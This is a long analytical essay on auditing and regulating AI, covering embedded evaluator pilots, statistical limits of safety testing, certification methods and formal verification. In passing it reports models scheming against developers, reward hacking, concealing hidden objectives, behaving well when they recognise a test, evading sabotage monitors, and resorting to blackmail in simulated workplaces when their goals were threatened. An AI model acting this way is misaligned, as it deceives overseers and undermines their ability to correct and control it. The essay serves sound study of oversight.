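OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

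The assessors have research questions to answer, with no pass mark. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them, and whether anyone would notice from the models' reasoning (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). This is useful because OpenAI relies on its own tests when it decides whether to release a model.

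Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

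Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, and soon used it. By 4 December it was reporting that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) says the restrictions may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. An inconclusive report is disappointing, but it is much better than a reassuring one from an assessor that couldn't disclose what it had not seen.

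### Can anyone audit without an agreed method?

The main objection to outside checks is that an auditor without an agreed method can only check whether a company followed its own policy. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues raise related doubts about AI audits in the United States. Experts don't agree on how to measure qualities such as fairness, no federal agency was well placed to conduct audits at the time, and it is notoriously difficult to ensure that private auditors are independent and accurate.

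The objection fits Illinois and the White House commitments fairly well. Even there, checking a company against its own policy has some value, because a state can't punish breaches until somebody finds them, and an auditor already working on site can do that.

METR's work at Anthropic went further, using the company's own threshold and data to reach a less comfortable conclusion than the one Anthropic had published. But METR could not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. Its main benchmark analysis put the acceleration at 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the threshold of 2 lies well inside the interval. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR then had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and its figure of about 80 per cent was largely a judgment. A company can reasonably treat a finding of "plausibly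 crossed" as a reason for caution, but a regulator could hardly base a fine on it.

Supporters of auditing reply that auditors develop methods by getting access to companies and repeating their reviews. The November assessment is a small example. Brinsa points out that one of the most useful facts METR obtained was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. A law could easily require developers to report these dates, and an inspector could check them against company records. Reviews can also improve what companies publish. After a review earlier in the year, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public risk report along the lines they had discussed.

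Financial auditing gives the reply some historical support. In the early 1930s, the US Congress made independent audits compulsory for companies selling shares to the public, before there was an official body of accounting standards. In 1938 it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of assets, including stock in warehouses that did not exist. Its auditors had examined the paperwork but had not counted the stock or asked the supposed customers to confirm their debts, because auditors did not normally do so. The accountants' professional body made both checks standard the following year.

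So audits can become compulsory before the methods exist, and a failed audit can show which method is missing. But the accountants improved their methods only after a large fraud, and they had an easier problem. Everyone knew what it meant for a warehouse to contain drugs, and anyone could go and look. Some questions about AI developers are similarly easy to check, such as whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. It is harder to establish whether a model would deceive its users under the right conditions, and auditors could try every year without getting much better at it.

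### Who pays the auditor

Accountants also learned that access and a method are not enough for a reliable audit if the auditor needs the client's money. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. In response, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors.

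The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions, and these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

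When it hired Accenture, Anthropic similarly acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator itself. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators. But a common pool would reproduce only part of the Gujarat scheme, where inspectors could repeat a measurement by putting a probe in the same chimney. A second team at Anthropic would have to decide for itself which models to include and how much weight to give the interviews, and it might arrive at 1.3 instead of 2 even if neither team made a mistake.

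## The law should not ask for what cannot be shown

If an auditor who works inside the company, interviews its staff and sees its internal data still can't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, the problem may be the threshold. Some critics of AI law argue along these lines. They agree that nobody can currently demonstrate some of the properties the law requires, but they draw opposite conclusions. Some would limit the duty to what developers can show, while others would ban a system until its developer can show that it is safe.

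### An inventory of 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu provide the most systematic support for the premise. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and policies and recorded what each one requires, what would have to be true of the model for the requirement to make sense, what evidence the document accepts, and how much access that evidence assumes. They rank access on a scale adapted from Casper, Ezell and colleagues, with inspection by state bodies, as in China, at the top.

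They then compared this with the access that outside evaluators such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute routinely had in 2024 and 2025. An instrument is green if that access is enough to check its claims, amber if agreed protocols for secure access could provide the missing access, and red if checking them would require access that evaluators do not have at scale.

Sixteen of the 21 were rated amber, and a United Nations resolution got no rating. The three reds are the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. Only Singapore's scheme is partly green. It includes AI Verify, a software toolkit with a governance questionnaire. The toolkit measures properties such as demographic bias and robustness to specified inputs against metrics fixed in advance, and an outsider can repeat the tests using only the system's outputs. The scheme rates well because little is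 claimed on the basis of these tests. SB 53 is red because it accepts a company's own account of whether its model lacks certain dangerous properties, and Seth and Sankarapu think a report on catastrophic risk means little unless the company can establish that it does.

The colour ratings depend partly on judgment. SB 53, Article 55 of the AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act have the same access coding (behaviour plus documents), but SB 53 is red and the other two are amber because of a judgment about what SB 53 implicitly claims. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly normative, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text. They tried other ratings for the five most debatable ambers and still found no instrument whose claims an outsider could fully verify. Their baseline for access predates METR's arrangement at Anthropic and OpenAI's embedded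 assessors, so some ambers may already deserve a better rating.

### Presence and absence

Their distinction between types of claim is more useful than the colours. A behavioural test covers only a system's outputs and actions. It can show that a model has an ability, since one success is enough, and it can measure bias or robustness on specified inputs. It provides much weaker evidence for an absence claim (a claim that the system lacks some property, such as a hidden objective). A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. More behavioural tests won't distinguish the two if the model can recognise a test, as some models can.

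Aviation and medicine also rely on tests and safety cases, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that engineers know far more about how aircraft and medical devices fail than about how AI systems fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what can go wrong. Lawmakers often require a process because they can't verify the outcome. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for most purposes, but they object to laws on the gravest risks whose wording goes beyond what the process can show.

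They find a similar mismatch in Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. A provider could arguably satisfy the article by supplying a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the model, even if the map is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

### A pilot with evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu would not drop the difficult claims yet. They propose a voluntary pilot in which a provider makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rates, the provider supplies three kinds of internal evidence:

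| Evidence | What the provider has to show | Minimum result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A simple classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether a request is of the forbidden kind | A score (AUROC) of at least 0.95 |
| Activation patching | Refusals drop when the provider disables particular components | An effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations |
| Before-and-after comparison | The mechanism appeared during safety training | Any positive difference |

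A score of 0.95 means that the probe correctly ranks a forbidden request against a harmless one 95 times in 100. An outside verifier repeats all three analyses inside a secure enclave, hardware that keeps the model's weights sealed. The computing budget is fixed in advance, for instance at one day on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The verifier publishes the result even if the evidence fails, and the provider can't negotiate a lower minimum.

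The pilot has everything the braking rule has: a defined property, a pass mark, a repeatable method and a checker with access. The problem is the choice of property. Behavioural tests can already measure refusals fairly well. But the verifier must be able to decide each claim on a set of test cases, and a provider would struggle to put "has no hidden objective" into that form. The pilot would therefore improve the evidence for testable claims well before it improved the evidence for the claims that prompted it.

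Model size is another limit. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible in enclaves for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they call full patching on frontier models of more than 405 billion parameters "aspirational". They also warn that a provider could train a model to satisfy the probe. If the pilot can't produce reproducible evidence, they say, governments should "narrow the claims" that developers have to substantiate.

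They list three developments over the next two or three years that would change their minds:

- evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model;
- pilots show that internal evidence is no better than good behavioural tests at telling a safe model from a cleverly deceptive one;
- oversight bodies routinely accept evidence about a company's processes as sufficient proof that a catastrophic risk is absent.

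The first two would be good reasons to reconsider. The third is weaker, because a regulator can accept bad evidence, as the EPA did for years when it certified Volkswagen's diesels.

### Narrowing the duty

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, accuses the AI Act of "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems". Raposo calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gained time. The Good Lobby, an advocacy group, also objects that a delay is not a solution and warns that the rules may have become too complicated to work as intended.

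This fairly describes what happened to Articles 14 and 15, which will apply later but with no clearer test for compliance. The amending regulation added another duty without a clear test, the ban on intimate images.

A duty can be too burdensome and still be provable. Keeping detailed logs, for example, is tedious but easy to check. A legislature trying to reduce the burden might well drop that duty and keep the duty to avoid discrimination, which is reasonable to ask but hard to prove.

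Software may eventually reduce the burden instead. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system. They propose an automated "Inspector" that checks the system against the law and a "Mechanic" that fixes the problems it finds. To check robustness, the Inspector would still need a test and a pass mark. It would also need accurate information, and Marino and Lane acknowledge that verifying untrusted suppliers' reports without direct access is an open problem.

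A narrower Article 15 could work well for a hiring tool. The law might require the provider to test the tool on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and to publish how often the scores differ. An inspector could repeat that test. The provider would no longer have to show that the tool is robust in general, and some discrimination would go unnoticed, but the remaining duty would be enforceable.

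Narrowing the law would leave much larger gaps for frontier models. A law confined to what behavioural tests can support would cover bias and known abilities, but not a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. Supporters of narrow duties can reply that an unprovable duty doesn't control those risks either, and may give the public the false impression that somebody has checked. That is largely true before any harm occurs. A broad duty can still be useful afterwards, as it was when NHTSA secured the Autopilot recall without a specific standard for attentiveness, but enforcement after a catastrophe would come too late.

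### Guaranteed safe AI

The opposite conclusion is that missing proof should count against the system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that a system is safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. They don't think tests alone can provide such evidence. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

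"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes building three components around an AI system. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model is a mathematical model of how the system's outputs affect the world. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification within that world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. A fairly simple program can check a formal proof, even if nobody understands how the AI works.

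This is easiest for narrow tasks. If an AI translates a program from one programming language to another, the specification can require that the new program behave the same as the old one and contain none of the security flaws on a given list. The world model only has to cover the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

It is very hard to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for human unpredictability by giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. This is suitably cautious, but if those behaviours include misusing a chemistry lesson, the verifier may have to reject the lesson.

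A proof is also only as good as the world model. In a simple example, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step. If the verifier has proved a system safe for *n* steps, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error of one in 10,000 per step, over 10,000 steps, this gives

$$0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

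So the proof guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of safety. To guarantee 99 per cent over the same period, the developer would need a world model that errs about once in a million steps. Shortening the period also works, because with the original model the proof guarantees 99 per cent over 100 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless the verifier clears it again. A regulator could similarly issue approvals that expire.

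Critics object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good argument for asking developers to state their assumptions, but a weaker one for making proof a condition of release. AI has become much better at producing computer-checked proofs since 2024, but that mostly helps with verification. Someone still has to define harm and model the people a chatbot talks to. If the law required a full guarantee today, almost certainly no general-purpose chatbot could be sold.

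Dalrymple and colleagues want research on a range of methods, from simple tests to full proofs, and expect useful partial results such as provably secure software, remote kill switches and verified sensors. A law could require proof for components like these long before it could for a whole model.

### The superintelligence bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would put the burden on developers and go considerably further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

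The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules and a review process. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar argued that relying on voluntary commitments, based on companies' own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". The comparison with cars supports his view that companies shouldn't decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But vehicle authorities already have agreed tests for most of a car, while the new department would have to develop its tests from scratch during the pause.

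Another part of the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call mentions others, including the capacity to deceive people and the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

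This ban would be easier to enforce than most of the duties in AI law, because a prosecutor would have to show that an ability is present, which behavioural tests do well. But the ban is broad, since any capable chatbot can write a convincing lie. Reason points out that the sponsors described today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, so by their own account the bill would outlaw existing systems. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might allow some of these systems to stay legal, but the developer would then have to make another absence claim by showing that the capability was really gone.

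For some supporters, a ban is the purpose. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who considers an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the current path and would welcome a ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, could accept a pause of several years while regulation and alignment improve, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

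The pause and the permanent ban rest on different arguments. The pause would end once someone had a method for showing that a system is safe. The ban would apply even to a superintelligent system that its developer had proved safe, so its supporters need a further reason, such as that people should not hand over control at all. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. The original bill uses that term once, without defining it.

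### Stating what each kind of evidence can establish

Seth and Sankarapu's first proposal is a more modest reform that lies between these positions. The law would specify what tests, documents and red-teaming can establish, and would set different standards of proof for bounded abilities and hidden properties. Under Article 55, for instance, a good test result could count as evidence that a model refused certain requests under certain conditions, but not that it has no hidden objective. A company could then no longer present those refusals as proof that no such objective exists, and the authority would know which risks nobody had ruled out.

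Legislators would still have to decide what a developer must do about those risks. They could require developers to assume that the model has a hidden objective and show that their safeguards would contain it, an approach researchers call AI control. Seth and Sankarapu regard it as a supplement because current laws often require evidence about the model itself, but a legislature could change that requirement. Testers can plant attempts at sabotage and measure how many the monitoring catches, and a regulator could set a required minimum. But the result depends on how good the testers are, and a model more capable than they are might find a way past the monitoring that they had missed.

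## How much safety can testing prove?

Suppose a monitor catches all 300 acts of sabotage that testers plant. It may catch every such act, or it may miss one in 200 on average and have been lucky in the test. A short calculation shows how much a perfect test record can prove about a monitor, a car or a chatbot.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

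$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system's failure rate were above 3/*n*, it would get through *n* trials without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. With the same confidence, 300 trials without a miss show that the monitor's miss rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 such trials.

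If the system fails during the test, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. An image generator that produces three forbidden images in 10,000 attempts therefore has a failure rate below about 7.8 in 10,000, at least for attempts like those the testers made.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars sometimes kill people and the company wants to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, it has to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8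 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that self-driving cars match human drivers. This is one reason Waymo's record is more informative about injuries than deaths.

Confirming the EU's indicative figure for driverless vehicles, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 12 hours a day would need almost seven years to do this.

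Chatbots are easier to test in bulk. To show that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in fewer than one in a million conversations, a company needs three million clean trials, which it can run by computer. But a service with a billion conversations a day could meet that standard and still give almost 1,000 dangerous answers a day. To show that it gives fewer than one a day, the company would need three billion clean trials.

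### What software engineers learned

Engineers ran into this problem long before chatbots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A computer that just meets this limit runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

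Butler and Finelli also examined the popular shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extrapolating. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent between the first fix and the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

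These figures are for systems that take in new data ten times a second. A system that handles only one input a day has far fewer chances to fail. Butler and Finelli put its expected testing time for the same standard at 1.3 years, if a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. A hiring tool is much closer to this second case, because it makes relatively few decisions and a tester can run old applications through it quickly. For many of the AI Act's high-risk uses, it is therefore harder to establish the right answer for each trial than to run enough trials.

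Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. Take an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another million. Greater confidence must rest on reasons from outside the test.

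A developer's good track record is one such reason, but it provides limited support. If a developer's last *n* products all met the required standard, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will. After ten successes, that is 92 per cent, assuming the new product is much like the old ones. This matters for process-based rules, which rely on the idea that developers who follow good procedures build safe products. Such developers may well build safe products more often, but a regulator can't infer a failure rate of one in a billion from good procedures.

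Aviation limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours, and writers on AI regulation often cite it as the industry that solved this problem. But Littlewood and Strigini note that this limit excluded software faults. In a later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they describe the aviation software standard as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepting some other, insufficient method. Airliners have an excellent safety record, but it accumulated over decades of flying, and no test could have established it in advance.

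Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the doubt is then about whether the test equipment works and whether answers are judged correctly. A company that runs three million test conversations will have to use another AI model to grade most of them. If the grader doesn't detect a certain kind of dangerous answer, running more conversations won't reveal it.

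### Why the bound is too generous for AI

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of real use, the trials are independent, the system stays the same and nobody is trying to make it fail. AI systems often violate all four conditions.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, explain why unrepresentative test cases matter more for AI than for cars. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, Newton's laws imply that it will also protect them at 30, so one test covers many crashes. There is no such theory for neural networks. They imagine a regulator that tests a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. By chance, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refuses every request containing "help" would get a perfect score, but it would still tell a child how to build a bomb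 if the child asked without using that word.

Their conclusion that it is currently impossible to know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour goes too far. A random sample of real conversations would support the 3/*n* bound without any theory of how the model works, just as a pollster with a random sample of voters doesn't need a theory of why people vote as they do. But most safety benchmarks are lists of questions that somebody wrote, and before a product's release there are no real conversations to sample.

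*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports a result from Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent after minor changes in syntax. If a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests, the bound puts its failure rate below 0.3 per cent, but only for requests worded like those in the test. Some of the switches may have been towards refusal, and newer models may be more consistent. Even so, a shift of a few percentage points would be far larger than the 0.3 per cent bound.

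Trials are often less independent than they look. A company might produce three million test conversations by making 1,000 small variations on each of 3,000 scripts. If the variations on a script always succeed or fail together, the company has effectively run only 3,000 trials, and it can claim only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, rather than below one in a million.

AI products also change frequently. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness. Three weeks after its conformity assessment, the provider updates the documents the chatbot draws on, and the share of invented answers rises from 4 to 9 per cent. The model itself has not changed, and the AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". Strictly speaking, every change sets *n* back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini make the same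 point about repairs, since a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. The practical answer, which Paul and Nandy propose, is to automate the tests and rerun them after each change. This is feasible for thousands of trials but expensive for billions.

Adversaries are the hardest problem for testing. If one random attempt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, someone who makes a million attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attackers do much better than chance because they learn from their failures. The failure rate among ordinary users is useful, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can achieve.

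### Statistical certification, step by step

Levy and Perl propose a pass mark and a test method for AI law, which has neither. A public authority would first set a maximum failure probability and define the input variations that the system must handle, such as glare on a camera lens. The developer would then use two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system stays within the limit. Neither tool requires access to the model's internals.

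RoMA tests a system's response to small random changes in a single input. For a neural network that labels images, it works like this:

1. Take an image that the network labels correctly and make, say, 1,000 copies with small random changes.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula (the Box-Cox transformation) and check again. If they still don't fit, stop without a result.
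4. Use the average and the spread of the scores to calculate how much of the curve lies above the confidence level at which a wrong label counts as a failure.

In an example from Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, the scores had an average of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, and a wrong label counted as a failure above 0.60. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average:

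$$\frac{0.60-0.499}{0.059} \approx 1.7$$

About 96 per cent of a normal distribution lies below this point, so the network would withstand about 96 per cent of such changes.

RoMA can estimate the rate of a rare failure without observing one. If all 1,000 scores are well below the threshold, the 3/*n* bound only puts the failure rate below 0.3 per cent, whereas RoMA can extend the curve and arrive at a much lower figure. But that extra precision comes entirely from the assumption about the curve. A failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average, and 1,000 scores will rarely include one more than four standard deviations above it. The check in step 3 can therefore confirm that the curve fits where there are scores, but not far out in the tail, where the failures are.

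Even with simple images, the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution often fails without rescaling. Levy and Katz tested a network on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the scores followed a normal distribution without rescaling for fewer than 13 per cent of them. With rescaling, RoMA produced a result for about 90 per cent. The results also differed between categories, with random changes more than four times as likely to cause a failure with cats as with trucks. A regulator could use results for each category to set a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs.

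gRoMA extends the method from one image to a whole category. It runs RoMA on a random set of images, averages the scores and adds a margin of error. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, acknowledge that this depends on an expert who can supply representative images. The margin comes from a result called Hoeffding's inequality. For 99 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is no more than *t* above the average, the number of images required is

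$$m = \frac{\ln 100}{2t^2}$$

A margin of one percentage point takes about 23,000 images, which is quite practical.

### The braking system

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three causes of trouble: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. Each cause *i* gets its own limit δᵢ, weighted by how often the car meets that condition, ωᵢ, and the total must stay within the overall limit:

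$$\sum_i \omega_i\,\delta_i \le 10^{-9}$$

The developer collects images of pedestrians that the network recognises correctly, simulates each kind of trouble and uses gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the bound is within the limit, the system gets its certificate.

This is a sensible way to turn a general duty into a list of tests, but the case study describes a procedure and reports no measured failure rate for any braking system. Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires, but they don't give the number. With *t* = 10⁻⁹, the formula above gives 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Processing them at a billion images a second would take about 73 years.

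They concede that Hoeffding's inequality is notoriously conservative. A better formula would greatly reduce the number of images, but without further assumptions it could not go below about 4.6 billion, which is what the 3/*n* bound gives when adjusted to 99 per cent confidence. The limit is also set per hour of driving, but the tools measure failures per image, and a camera takes many images in an hour.

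### How accurate is RoMA?

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with an exact method on small artificial networks. The exact method divides the range of possible inputs into ever smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe ones. It finished within a day for six networks, and RoMA's estimate was within one percentage point of the true value for all six.

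That is a good result for common failures. The true failure rates ranged from about 11 to 95 per cent, so the comparison reveals little about rare failures, for which an error of one percentage point would be enormous. In one case RoMA also erred in the dangerous direction, estimating a failure rate of 9.6 per cent when the true rate was 10.6. Levy and colleagues also tried the exact method on networks of about 300 neurons that help aircraft avoid collisions. It hadn't finished after 24 hours, so nobody knows how accurate RoMA's results for those networks are. Levy and Perl's summary nevertheless gives the impression that the comparison covered those networks.

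The tests on language were even more limited. Levy and colleagues had two versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, classify sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a normal distribution for 82 per cent of the sentences with one version and 75 per cent with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality check even after rescaling, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures, which Levy and colleagues could calculate because a sentence has a limited number of possible single-letter errors.

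Chatbots are harder to test because they write free text, so there is no short list of wrong labels whose confidence a tester could record. Levy and Perl accept that language models present distinct challenges. Where the normality check fails, they suggest narrowing the range of variations until it passes, for example by testing synonyms instead of typing errors, and declaring what the certificate leaves out. This is honest, but the certificate then doesn't cover the typing errors that users will still make. Levy and Perl also exclude fairness, malicious attacks and situations outside the defined range, and they warn that random sampling can miss a small but catastrophic weakness.

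This kind of certification could work now for image recognition with a limit of around one failure in 100 or 1,000, and it would be a real improvement on a provider's description of its own procedures. If the limit is one in a billion, it mostly replaces an impractical test with an assumption nobody can check.

### Why not prove it?

A formal proof covers every input in a defined range, so it needs no sampling. Researchers have proved safety properties of the small collision-avoidance networks. But proving such properties is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, while modern language models have billions of parameters. Stanovsky and colleagues note that even proving that a language model will always start a sentence with a capital letter is a problem of this kind.

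A proof is only as good as its model of the world, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993. Guaranteed safe AI also faces this problem, and a larger computer would not remove it.

### When the model knows it is a test

If testers look for a dangerous ability and don't find it, that proves little, because they may have asked in the wrong way or given up too soon. When they look for hidden objectives, the model may also behave well because it recognises the test, a problem central to Seth and Sankarapu's argument.

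The effect on the 3/*n* bound is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the remaining (1 − *r*)*n* tests provide any evidence about its behaviour in real use, so after *n* clean tests the bound on its rate of misbehaviour is

$$\frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

If a model passes 3,000 tests and recognises none of them as tests, the bound is 0.1 per cent. If it recognises nine in ten, the bound is 1 per cent. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, however many it passes. Testers don't know *r*, the share of tests the model recognises, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

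Seth and Sankarapu cite 2025 Anthropic experiments in which models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces when their goals were threatened. Claude Opus 4 did so in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since a less convincing scenario could have made the model both more likely to say it was being tested and less likely to blackmail. It is still a good reason to doubt that behaviour in an obvious test will carry over to real use.

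### Looking inside the model

Researchers have therefore tried to read a model's internal activity directly, most simply with linear probes. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu describe, probes detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. In another, probes showed that some reasoning models seemed to be preparing to refuse a harmful request until just before they answered, when the signal dropped sharply, a change that nobody could have seen from the answer alone.

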